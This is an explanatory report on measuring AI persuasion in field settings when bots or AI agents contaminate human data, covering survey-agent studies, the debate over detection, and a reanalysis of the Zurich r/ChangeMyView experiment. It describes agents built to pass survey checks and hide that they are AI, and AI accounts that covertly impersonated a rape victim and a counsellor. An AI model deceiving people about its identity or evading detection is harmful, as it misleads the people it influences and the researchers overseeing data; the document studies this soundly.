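# Measuring AI persuasion and deception in the field when other participants may be automated

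## Where automated participants enter a field evaluation

AI systems that hold conversations can change what people believe and do. Developers and academic researchers measure how well a given system does this, partly to judge the risk of releasing it. They measure both persuasion, which is any influence aimed at a person's beliefs or behaviour, and deception, which is influence that works by creating false beliefs. Many of these measurements take place in a laboratory or on a web page that the researchers built. A field evaluation instead measures what the system can do in a real setting, such as a public forum, a social network or a marketplace.

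In this report, the persuader is the party that tries to change a view, and the persuadee is the party whose view the evaluator measures. A counterpart is the persuadee, a rival persuader whose results serve as a comparison, or a judge who rates what the AI wrote. A counterpart is automated if software produces all or most of its behaviour. Contamination is the presence of automated or AI-assisted behaviour in data that researchers treat as human.

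### Why evaluators leave the laboratory

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a large controlled study, shows the strengths of laboratory research. It tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, recruited through crowdwork platforms, websites where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant marked a position from 0 to 100 on a policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then discussed it with the AI for at least five turns, while a control group read one-sided information cards. Everyone then marked a position again and could back it with money, for example by giving part of a bonus to a civic organisation.

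The researchers chose at random who talked to the AI, so they could attribute the difference between the groups to the conversation. But they invented the civic organisations, the funds and the supplements, and in the policy task they barred participants from leaving the browser window to stop them looking the organisations up. They concede that the study is "necessarily removed from real-world settings".

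Participants in such studies also know they are being observed, which may change how they behave (the Hawthorne effect). *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the abstract of a University of Zurich experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, gives this as a reason for going into the field, noting that crowdworkers are paid and aware of being observed. Paid participants also have to sit through an argument that a forum user could scroll past.

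*Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the established ways of experimenting on social media and finds that all of them trade control against ecological validity, which is how closely an experiment resembles real platforms and real behaviour. Surveys and mock platforms let researchers control who sees what, but they are less realistic. Experiments on live platforms are more realistic, but researchers have less control because they work with the tools of an ordinary user (posts, replies, messages, advertisements). Often neither the platform nor the people involved know that a study is under way, which raises problems of consent. The comparison rests on the researchers' own ratings on a three-step scale, but the pattern is hard to dispute.

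In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), accounts that looked either human or automated gave symbolic awards to Reddit users. Each award either praised the recipient's logic, emotional sensitivity or moral integrity, or said that a lottery had picked the recipient. The researchers then tracked what recipients did on the site and whether the effect spread to others. Because the experiment took place in a live setting, they could observe behaviour directly instead of asking people what they would do.

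### What the evaluator gives up

On a forum, the evaluator no longer chooses the counterparts, and whoever controls an account that replies becomes part of the experiment. Crowdwork falls in between, because the evaluator assigns the conditions but relies on the platform to vouch for participants the evaluator never sees.

Automated accounts complicate the usual praise for field experiments. Condom-Tibau and colleagues rate live platforms highly overall on ecological validity, which they take to include whether participants represent the population of interest. For a study of influence on humans, that rating holds only if the accounts belong to humans. If some are automated, an experiment can reproduce the platform faithfully and still miss the population the evaluator wants to study.

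In statistics, an estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to measure, including the population it refers to. "How often does this AI change the mind of a human forum user?" and "How often does this AI win a concession from whatever account posts on the forum?" are different estimands. An evaluator can compute one number from one set of forum threads and offer it as the answer to either question, and readers will usually take it as the answer about humans. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, asks researchers to specify which "target cognitive system" a study is about.

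### Three points of entry

The target of persuasion may be automated. Suppose a test AI argues on a local forum with an account that opposes a new bus lane. After four replies, the account posts that it has changed its mind. The account is run by a software agent, whose owner told it to be agreeable so that it builds a good reputation. The evaluator wrongly counts it as a persuaded resident.

An automated target can also alter the behaviour of the AI under test, which affects even measurements based only on that AI's messages. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, in a model's messages. The model produced them at higher rates in computer-generated dialogues than in conversations with real participants. The researchers think this is probably because simulated participants interact differently.

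The second way automated participants can enter is through the human baseline, the human performance against which evaluators compare the AI. For example, an evaluator might compare an AI seller in a marketplace with twenty human sellers, seven of whom paste each buyer's question into a chatbot and send back the answer. If the AI seller comes out barely ahead, the evaluator may conclude that it is about as persuasive as a person, even though the comparison was partly with another AI. Crude automation can instead make the AI look stronger than it is, because scripted accounts that post junk lower the baseline if they are counted as human sellers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that the AI can also look stronger than it is when human testers have too little time, too few tools or too little motivation. It asks evaluators to state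 what resources the humans had.

A human baseline can reasonably include AI help when readers know what help was allowed. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that build other agents, let its human participants use an AI coding assistant. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests research judgement, gave its experts an AI coder but barred AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. On a public forum nobody sets such a rule, so the baseline includes whatever AI help the other users happen to use.

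The last way automated participants can enter is as judges or bystanders, whose votes and replies serve as outcomes. Suppose an evaluator posts one comment by an AI and one by a human and counts upvotes for a day. A network of scripted accounts upvotes anything that mentions a certain brand of phone. The AI's comment happens to mention it and gets far more upvotes. The scripted voters caused the distortion, so checking the identities of the persuader and the persuadee would not have prevented it.

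Controlled studies also have judges. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find the manipulative cues. They disclosed this, so it isn't contamination, but they checked the model against annotations that came partly from crowdworkers. If many of those workers had asked a chatbot for the answer, the check would have compared AI with AI. Automated accounts could have entered the ChangeMyView experiment at every point, as the original posters it targeted, the other commenters who supplied its baseline, or the readers whose votes served as a sign of engagement.

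### Three kinds of contamination

The degree of human involvement behind the data varies, and it affects what an evaluator can do about automated participation. Survey researchers have worked out these distinctions in the most detail.

In an **AI-assisted response**, a human takes part and an AI writes or shapes some of the answers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues matched workers' ChatGPT histories with their records on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026). They counted a submission as affected when ChatGPT's output answered a question or "materially contributed" to the answer, whether or not the study allowed it. In 40% of the affected submissions they found a single exchange with the chatbot, so the person had apparently done most of the work. Rilla, Werner and colleagues mention several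 motives for using AI, including translation and better wording as well as saving effort and raising one's pay (*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, 2025).

**Agentic completion started by a human.** A person opens a study and gives the link to an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser. The agent reads the pages, clicks through the consent form and fills in the answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a survey on drone privacy to three commercial agents. The agent built on Anthropic's Claude filled in the optional feedback box, which most humans skip or answer briefly, in six of 35 attempts. It sometimes wrote there that an AI had completed the survey. Agents will not always be this easy to detect, since a participant who wants the money can tell the agent not to disclose that it is an AI.

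**An agent running alone inside a managed panel.** A managed panel is a pool of registered participants whose identities and past behaviour a company keeps on file. To work there without a human, an agent has to hold an account, build a credible history and go from study to study without standing out. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, insist on separating this from the case where a human hands the agent a survey link, because it is much harder to do. One of them works for the recruiter Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction doesn't depend on their authority. Leib Litman, cofounder of the rival recruiter CloudResearch, draws a similar distinction in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. He compares an agent taking its maker's own survey to robbing a piggy bank, and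 an agent getting into a platform's survey to robbing a vault. How much this difficulty should reassure researchers is part of a wider dispute over online surveys.

Evidence that establishes one kind of automated participation does little to establish the others. To show AI-assisted responding, a researcher needs traces of how the answer was written, such as chat logs, pasted text or odd typing rhythms. A single answer may reveal little about an agent, so researchers look at a whole session. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that agents imitating real respondents answered more of the optional questions than humans did and wrote answers that varied less in length. To show that an agent maintains a panel account on its own, a researcher needs evidence that the account survives over time. One completed survey proves almost nothing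 about this, and the platform holds the account histories and device records that would settle it.

Different remedies address different kinds of automation. Identity checks can keep out an agent that has no person behind it. They do nothing to stop a verified person from consulting a chatbot, and little to stop one from passing the check and then handing over to an agent. Rilla and colleagues point out that some agents return control to the human when they meet a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots. Blocking copy and paste or asking for spoken answers makes casual chatbot use more awkward, but the same researchers warn that screen-reading tools get around some of these barriers. In an open letter, Phelim Bradley, chief executive of Prolific, lists separate defences: identity verification, checks for non-human behaviour throughout a study, and a detector for AI-written free text. Sehgal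 and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which a free-text detector does not examine.

Rilla and colleagues describe AI use as a continuum from light help to full delegation, with no clear cutoffs. They also describe what they call spillover, in which people change their behaviour because they suspect that AI is present. Since a human produces that behaviour, it falls outside contamination as defined here, but it can still distort a result, and conspicuous bot checks may make spillover worse.

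All this also applies to forums, with some adjustment. One user polishes a comment with a chatbot, another lets an agent answer replies for an evening, and an agent may run a third account unsupervised. The panel's defences transfer less well, because many forums don't require proof of identity or pay their users.

### Automated accounts and AI-written text

Automated accounts and AI-written text are different, but people often quote studies that count one as if they had counted the other. A person can post a chatbot's essay from an ordinary account, and a scripted bot can cast votes or repeat a stock phrase without using AI.

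*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) searched Reddit comments from 2022 to 2024, including those on r/ChangeMyView, for text with the statistical marks of a language model. Its count could include a student who pasted in one long answer from a language model. It would miss a bot that only voted, as well as one that wrote only short comments, because the study excluded texts below 250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The share of accounts that were automated therefore can't be worked out from its figures.

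The confusion arises in crowdwork too. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, but the automated cases they detected looked more like old-fashioned bots than AI agents. Litman's team investigated suspected bots on Amazon's crowdwork site MTurk and found that they were people. When shown pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, 96% of these respondents gave the Indian name, and video interviews confirmed that humans were using the accounts. These respondents damaged the data, but a remedy aimed at software would not have addressed the cause.

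Any method for telling humans from machines makes errors in both directions. Its sensitivity is the share of automated cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of human cases it does not flag. Making a detector stricter usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Wang and colleagues set detectors to flag 5% of human respondents, a specificity of 95%. At that setting, the best existing detectors caught 12% of agent-completed surveys on average, and their own method caught 28%.

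A test with high specificity can also mislead when automation is rare. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave their tests to people in person, and 2.4% of them failed. Suppose a study has 1,000 participants, ten of them agents, and a test with that error rate catches all ten. It will also flag about 24 humans, so most of the flagged participants will be human. An evaluator therefore needs the test's false-positive and false-negative rates, and a rough estimate of prevalence (the true share of accounts, participants or submissions that are automated or AI-assisted), to interpret a count of flagged accounts.

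## Three views on what the measurements are worth

Researchers draw different conclusions from the same risk of contamination. Some hold that researchers can no longer assume that unsupervised online data comes from humans. Others think the risk is real but exaggerated, and that well-run platforms already control it. A smaller group, mostly sociologists and computational social scientists, thinks the mixture of people and machines is itself what researchers should study. Much of the debate has taken place in letters about surveys to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The debate matters for persuasion research because evaluators usually infer a change of mind from the same material, an answer on a scale or a few lines of text.

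### A coherent answer no longer shows a human

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood attacks what he calls the foundational assumption of the field, that "a coherent response is a human response". The assumption used to work well enough because a filter for incoherence caught both inattentive people, who contradicted themselves or missed instructions, and simple scripts, which typed gibberish. Westwood built an agent on a language model, gave it an invented demographic profile and a memory of its earlier answers, and found that it passed nearly all the standard checks. One of its personas, an 88-year-old woman, reported three children but no hours spent at children's sports, because her children had grown up.

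This argument puts the burden of proof on the researcher. If both a person and a program can pass a filter, passing it is weak evidence of which one answered, so a researcher who wants to write "people think" needs other evidence that people answered. The argument holds even if few agents are active now. Westwood says he does not believe synthetic respondents dominate online panels, and he expects that nobody will be able to measure their number exactly.

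Other papers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed existing safeguards to deal with inattention and misunderstanding, whereas an agent can adapt to them. *A Crisis of Unverifiable Data* argues that researchers have few ways to check who takes part in their studies, and that if they leave the checking to a recruitment company, even the most reputable one, they cannot verify the data themselves. It cites a set of irregularities on Prolific as an example.

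Human participants sometimes guess what a study is looking for and adjust their answers to fit, which psychologists call a demand effect. Westwood thinks AI agents may do the same, and that this may be a more pervasive danger than deliberate manipulation of polls. He gave his agent a well-known experiment that asks respondents whether they would support an American military strike on another country. The experimenters vary whether that country is a democracy, and they expect more support for striking one that isn't. Asked afterwards what the study was about, the agent guessed correctly in more than 84% of trials. Its personas supported a strike on a non-democracy 57% of the time and on a democracy 23% of the time, a gap of 34 points. In an earlier replication with human respondents, the figures were 50% and 41%, a gap of nine points. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agent's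 gap exceeded the human one by only three points.

These results do not prove that the guess produced the answers. A language model may have learned a more clear-cut version of public opinion about democracies than the public holds, which would widen the gap whatever the model inferred about the study. For Westwood's purposes, the direction of the error matters more than its cause. Careless humans and crude bots add random noise, which usually makes an effect harder to see. An agent whose answers favour the hypothesis makes the effect look bigger, and few researchers recheck a result they hoped for. The purpose of a persuasion study is even easier to guess, because the participant states an opinion, hears arguments against it, and states the opinion again.

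Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in the letter *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, extended the warning from opinions to reaction times, which psychologists had long considered safe because they depend on perception and movement. They recruited 39 participants through Prolific for a Posner cueing task, a standard test of how quickly people respond when a cue draws their attention to part of the screen. They simulated a crude bot by drawing reaction times at random from a bell curve, and looked for participants whose data resembled it. Human reaction times normally have a long tail of slow responses, vary more when the average is slower, and depend partly on the previous trial. Several participants' data lacked at least one of these features. They concluded that statistical checks would eventually fail, and that psychologists would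 need to verify "the presence of a person, not of a plausible signal generator".

That evidence did not hold up. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalysed the data, compared them with an offline dataset from a similar task, and found the suspicion unfounded. He added that building a bot for a particular task would cost more than it could earn. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's group conceded that its markers could not show that bots were present, but it kept the warning and backed it with videos of bots performing three typical experiments. The group made these bots by prompting alone, which weakens the objection about cost. Completing an experiment is still easier than producing reaction times that pass for human ones. The group had first said that bots may already have entered its data. It now says only that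 they could enter such data, which is close to what Westwood had argued about surveys.

Westwood and Samuel Frederick tried to supply evidence from a real platform. In the title of their 2026 reply to Van der Stigchel's letter, they call contamination "real and substantial". Zhang and colleagues summarise the reply as an initial audit of one platform, with typing speed and pasting used as signs of AI. People also paste text and let their browsers complete words, so the strength of this evidence depends on how often people without AI help trigger the same flags.

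### "LLM Pollution"

A participant who uses a large language model (LLM) for only part of a study can still obscure the human behaviour that researchers want to measure. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) use "LLM Pollution" for any involvement of LLMs in online tasks meant to measure human responses. The term covers both the agent that Westwood worries about, which can complete a whole study, and the person who asks a chatbot to tidy a sentence. In their pilot study, one answer to an open question included the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

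They describe the damage from light and heavy use separately. When people take some help from a chatbot, their answers become more alike, because chatbot text varies less than human writing and follows the dominant patterns in its training data. Those patterns over-represent Western, educated and wealthy societies, so a sample recruited for its diversity may give answers that don't reflect that diversity. The help can also replace the mental process under study. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an emotional appeal works better than a statistical one, and the participant asks a chatbot to summarise each before replying. The summary may remove the emotion, and the evaluator then learns little about how people respond to it.

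Full delegation can also distort the comparison between experimental groups. Random assignment normally makes the groups comparable, so that the treatment explains the difference between them. But a language model may respond to the wording of each condition with habits learned from its training data, and the difference then reflects those habits. One person can also send agents to many studies at once.

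Rilla and colleagues add that spillover, AI's effect on people who are not using it in the study, can have causes other than suspicion. Someone who uses chatbots at work may use their phrasing in unaided answers, and there is evidence that spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT appeared. As AI use becomes normal elsewhere, participants may also start to think it acceptable in studies that forbid it. If this is right, even a perfect filter for machine text would not let researchers measure how people behaved before chatbots.

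Rilla and colleagues argue that eliminating AI-generated responses is probably not feasible, because detection tools and methods of evasion will keep improving against each other. They suggest that researchers aim to make AI use harder and less convenient. They describe their article as a synthesis of early anecdotal evidence and conceptual distinctions. It explains how the harm could arise but does less to establish how large it is.

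Westwood does not want researchers to abandon online studies either. He asks panel companies to disclose how they check their members, and researchers to treat cheap, easily joined samples with scepticism until someone shows that they are trustworthy. After his paper won a PNAS prize, he told his university that the technology to verify human participation exists and "we just need the will to implement it", according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). He is more guarded in the paper, where he warns that an identity check threatens privacy and does not establish who finishes the survey.

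### The case that the threat is overstated

Rothschild and colleagues submitted their reply to Westwood as a letter to PNAS on 27 February 2026. PNAS rejected it on 22 May, and they then published it unchanged. In the letter, they disclose that Andrew Gordon works at Prolific and that David Rothschild formerly advised it. Four of the five authors, all except Gordon, also helped write *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026), a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research.

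They first argue that Westwood and those who followed him do not distinguish between AI-assisted responses, agents launched by humans, and agents working alone in a panel. As a result, they say, evidence of the most common and mildest problem makes the rarest and most alarming one seem better supported. Westwood's introduction partly supports this complaint. It cites general estimates of survey fraud and a study in which Prolific participants admitted using AI for open-ended questions, then suggests that AI fraud is occurring. But polishing an answer with a chatbot is different from the fraud that Westwood's agent makes possible.

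Rothschild and colleagues also note in their letter that tested methods already exist for discouraging and detecting AI-assisted answers. They see no indication that Westwood and Frederick applied these methods before reporting how many responses they had flagged. A typical researcher who ran the usual quality controls would probably find fewer AI-assisted answers. Rothschild and colleagues therefore think the relevant comparison is with the data researchers would analyse after cleaning.

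In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon makes the related objection that Westwood called his agent human-like without testing it beside humans. Westwood concedes that he made no large side-by-side comparison, but answers that the agent only needs to be plausible enough to get through existing filters. That is a fair defence of the claim that the filters fail, but it supports less well the claim that nobody could tell the agent's data from a human sample. In the military strike experiment, where Westwood did have human results for comparison, the agent's answers differed from them a good deal. A human benchmark can also change how a researcher interprets a test. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 16% of the people they surveyed in person failed some of the proposed AI checks, so a high failure rate on those checks would not be evidence of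 agents.

Rothschild and colleagues also object that nobody can reproduce the evidence of real-world harm. They say that Westwood withheld his code, and that Westwood and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire, sampling protocol or method of analysis. But according to an October 2025 draft of Westwood's paper, he shared the code that generates the answers and reproduces the analysis, and withheld only the scripts that enter answers into a live survey, to prevent misuse. Zhang and colleagues built on his prompt. The missing scripts still matter to the dispute because they imitate the human typing and mouse movement that a platform would watch for. Westwood also didn't run that part of the agent when generating the answers for his main tests, because it was slow.

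### Surviving on a platform

The most substantial part of the letter distinguishes passing one survey from keeping up an identity in a managed panel. According to the letter, Prolific and CloudResearch look for anomalies across many completed surveys. An agent could answer one survey flawlessly and still be detected over a month, for instance if forty accounts shared a device or kept the same hours. Rothschild and colleagues say they would be swayed by evidence of agents that operate inside a real panel, keep their identities under the platform's scrutiny, and are numerous enough to alter results without producing detectable anomalies.

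Westwood anticipated some of this. He notes that an attacker would have to create accounts and then get the panel to select them, and he thinks closely managed panels are better placed to detect fraud than companies that only route people to a survey. But he also points out that panels already contain cruder bots, and infers that panels are poor at keeping intruders out. Both camps therefore agree that management helps, but they disagree about how much of it the companies do and whether outsiders should trust the companies' own accounts.

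Gordon also argues that fraud doesn't pay. Surveys pay little, good platforms allow one account per person and ration the work, and anyone they catch loses both the earnings and the account. But Westwood had calculated that an agent could complete a $1.50 survey for about five cents. Zhang and colleagues later reported that an agent tailored to evade their tests cost $6.23 per survey, for a payment of $1. The figures describe different agents. Whether fraud pays depends on the cost of an agent good enough to beat the defences in place, and that cost will change as models and defences do.

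A worry about priorities underlies the technical objections. Rothschild and colleagues fear that talk of an existential threat will draw money and attention away from better-documented problems and damage the reputation of methods that are largely protected. The Association for Psychological Science quotes two researchers who don't see bots as the main problem. Leib Litman of CloudResearch says the trouble with online data is humans, and a researcher named Sulik attributes much careless answering to frustrating, boring surveys. Sulik suggests that researchers take their own survey, or have an honest friend take it, before blaming bots.

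Westwood has questioned the independence of some of the evidence on this side. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports his response to a Prolific-funded study, led by Gordon, that found few AI agents on most platforms. Westwood said he had declined an invitation to collaborate on it. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake in the outcome and said outsiders could not verify the findings because the company had not released its detector. His comments were about that study, not the PNAS letter, though Gordon is an author of both.

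Each side has withheld the tool the other would need to test its claims. Both have a reason, since publishing the tools would help fraudsters use the agent and evade the detector. Gordon has invited Westwood to run his agent against Prolific's checks. Readers would learn more from such a trial than from either side's own tests, particularly if someone with no stake in the result supervised it.

On this view, an evaluator of persuasion should recruit persuadees from a platform that manages its members, apply the usual controls, and report what those controls removed. How reassuring this is depends on the platform. Gordon concedes that poorly designed surveys on badly protected platforms may be vulnerable, and public forums have few of a panel's defences.

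### Measuring influence in a mixed society

Westwood and his critics both assume that a machine's answer is an error in a study of people. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), from another body of research, instead assumes that humans and machines "form a single social system", and reviews what happens in such systems on Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia and in financial markets. The paper is not about evaluations of AI persuasion, but its argument implies that if people already form their opinions in a crowd that includes machines, a study of influence among humans alone does not describe the conditions in which people now form them.

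They describe three ways machines alter a collective outcome. First, machines behave differently from people, so the outcome changes even if no human notices them. Second, people treat machines differently when they recognise them, for example by cooperating less in economic games, and machines also deal with one another. Third, machines change how people behave towards each other. In one experiment with small teams, a robot that expressed vulnerability made its human teammates more likely to admit mistakes and console one another.

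This last effect is a problem for an evaluator who hopes to clean the data. On a forum where users have spent a year arguing with automated accounts and accusing each other of being bots, an evaluator might correctly identify and delete every automated account. The remaining users would still have the habits and suspicions they formed that year when they encountered a persuasive message. The sample would be entirely human, but it would not show how those people would have behaved if the bots had never been there.

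The review also questions whether one-to-one conversations capture most of the influence. In some computer models of how beliefs spread, bots with a weak effect on each individual carry a message further than pushy users do, because they don't drive their followers away. Their numbers, persistence and good position in the network make up for the weakness of each contact. Researchers could ask everyone an account had tried to persuade whether it changed their mind and find almost no effect, even though opinion across the forum had moved. These models depend on their assumptions, so they show that such influence is possible but not how large it would be on a real forum.

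Researchers can study the mixture of humans and bots experimentally. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, highlight a design by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) that separates what a machine does from what people believe about it. Participants repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a human or a bot, and the experimenters told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but the advantage disappeared when participants learned that they were dealing with a bot. An evaluator could likewise vary actual and stated identity separately to learn whether an AI persuades through its arguments or because readers think it is a person. The Reddit awards experiment took a related approach, using some accounts that looked human and others that looked automated.

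Holme and Tsvetkova (2025) say in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* that understanding this emerging society is the most pressing reason to experiment with AI agents, apart from the availability of the new tools. Nobody in this group suggests that researchers should welcome hidden bots, and Tsvetkova and colleagues consider them more problematic than declared ones. They suggest that experimenters might deploy hidden bots only where such bots already exist.

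The approach has several limits. The 2024 review deliberately leaves out humans who use bots and bots that humans assist, so it does not cover the forum user who pastes in a chatbot's reply. Most of the machines it discusses were simple, and many were less open to influence than people are, which may not hold for conversational agents. Tsvetkova and colleagues also say that machines' effects vary with their number, their algorithms and their place in the network, so a finding from one forum in March may not apply after a wave of new agents arrives in June. Researchers would still need to know who is human, because the review calls for experiments that compare mixed groups with human-only and machine-only ones, and nobody can assemble a human-only group without verifying its members.

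### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions, and a person can side with Westwood on one and Rothschild on another.

- How much does contamination bias a result? Westwood argues that a small number of agents can cause meaningful errors because they push in the same direction. Rothschild and colleagues want to see it happen in a real panel. The answer depends on how many counterparts are automated and on how differently they respond from the people around them.

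- How common is it? Some of the quarrel here is about place. Gordon has managed panels in mind, while Tsvetkova and colleagues draw on markets and social networks where automation is routine. A low figure for one kind of site does not contradict a high figure for another.

- Can anyone detect it? Westwood and Rilla and colleagues expect an arms race with no final winner. Gordon calls detection a solvable problem, but he relies on devices and network signals, while Westwood's case rests mainly on how convincing the answers are. An evaluator on a public forum usually sees only what an account posts and when.

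- What would count as verifying a human counterpart? An identity check at the start is not enough for Westwood. Live supervision closes more of the gap, but it brings back the observed, artificial setting that evaluators went into the field to escape.

- Whose behaviour is the evaluation about? More data will not answer this one, because the right estimand depends on the decision that the result has to inform. A developer who needs to know how many people a model could mislead needs a number for humans. A forum's moderators, deciding whether to admit AI accounts, may care more about what happens to the whole discussion, automated replies included.

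## How automated participants change a measured effect

An evaluator who doesn't know how many counterparts were automated, or how they behaved, can't correct a contaminated result but can still work out how much automation it would take to overturn that result. The University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView is a good test case because the researchers reported a very large effect and had little control over who the counterparts were.

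### The ChangeMyView experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing enough to reconsider awards it a "delta". Deltas are convenient for measuring persuasion because posters record their own changes of mind in public, so no experimenter has to ask them.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich researchers answered posts there with AI-written comments, without disclosing that an AI had written them. As they describe in *Can AI Change Your View?*, they assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the Generic condition, the language models received only the post's title and text. In the Personalization condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's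 last 100 posts and comments. In the Community Aligned condition, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they had trained further on comments that had won deltas.

The software skipped posts that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, when the oldest model's training data ended. For each remaining post, it generated 16 candidate replies, and a language model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. A researcher read the replies to make sure they were harmless. An account then posted the winning reply after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes.

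The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded posts that were gone by the end, which left 478. The share of replies that won a delta was 0.180 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.25) in the Personalization condition, 0.168 (0.12 to 0.23) in the Generic condition, and 0.090 (0.05 to 0.14) in the Community Aligned condition. For human commenters it was 0.027.

That last figure, the human baseline, includes only comments that reply directly to the original post, because the forum's rules require those to dispute some part of the poster's view. The researchers credited such a comment with a delta if the poster awarded one anywhere in the discussion beneath it, a fairly generous way to count. They also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The Personalization condition did better than 99.4% of these users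 and 98.2% of the "experts" among them, who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

Random assignment makes the three AI conditions comparable with one another, but not with the human commenters, and the headline result depends on the comparison with humans. Human commenters pick the posts they want to answer, while the software answered any post that passed its filter. The researchers checked whether the AI did better because it replied quickly, and found that its lead remained after they accounted for timing.

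The researchers contacted the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* (2025) reports that Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and that the university said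 the results would not be published.

The Zurich study's result rests on an extended abstract, in which the researchers describe no attempt to check whether the original posters or the rival commenters behind the baseline were automated. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, criticise the study for having no controls for bots and say it may have tested how well language models persuade other language models. They do not estimate how much this would matter. The Zurich researchers reported that no user suspected their accounts of posting AI text, and took this as a warning about how easily bots could blend in. By the same reasoning, the researchers might not have noticed an automated poster.

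Nobody seems to have published a new estimate of the effect since. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI's comments, which the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. The archive doesn't show which condition each comment belonged to, so they studied the wording and did not recalculate the delta rates. The AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or a personal experience, in 43% of the comments, and disagreed with or corrected the poster in 93%. They also report that forum members had asked whether the researchers could verify that they were dealing with humans.

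### If some of the posters were automated

Let p be the share of the analysed posts that came from automated accounts. The delta rate that the researchers observed is then an average of two rates, weighted by how common each kind of poster is:

observed rate = (1 − p) × human rate + p × automated rate

Here the human rate is the share of human posters who gave the AI a delta, and the automated rate is the same share for automated posters. Rearranging gives the quantity that the evaluator wants:

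human rate = (observed rate − p × automated rate) / (1 − p)

The rate at which automated posters gave deltas is unknown, but it must lie between 0 and 1, which puts bounds on the human rate. The observed rate in the Personalization condition was 0.180. If 10% of the posters were automated and all of those gave the AI a delta, the human rate was (0.180 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.089. If none of them did, it was 0.180 / 0.90, or 0.20. The contamination could therefore have roughly doubled the apparent effect or slightly reduced it, and we can't tell which from the observed rate.

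The table gives the human rate implied by an observed rate of 0.180 for other shares of automated accounts. It starts at 2.5% because La Cava and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 2.5% of Reddit posts were AI-generated, though that estimate is a share of posts, not accounts.

| Share of analysed posts from automated accounts | Human rate if they always award a delta | Human rate if they do so half the time | Human rate if they never do |
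|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.159 | 0.172 | 0.185 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.163 | 0.189 |
| 10% | 0.089 | 0.144 | 0.200 |
| 15% | 0.035 | 0.124 | 0.212 |
| 20% | impossible | 0.100 | 0.225 |

The impossible case is impossible because if 20% of posters were automated and always gave a delta, the observed rate would be at least 0.20, not 0.180. Sampling error widens all of these ranges. If 10% of posters were automated and we use the ends of the confidence interval instead of 0.180, the human rate could be anywhere from 0.033 to 0.28.

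An evaluator can also turn the formula around and ask how much automation it would take to explain the AI's advantage away. Suppose that humans gave the AI deltas only as often as they gave them to other people, at the baseline rate of 0.027. Then

p = (0.180 − 0.027) / (automated rate − 0.027)

To explain the result, automated accounts would have to make up about 16% of posters if they always awarded the AI a delta, or about 32% if they did so half the time. The Community Aligned result is easier to explain this way, since about 6% would be enough if they always awarded a delta.

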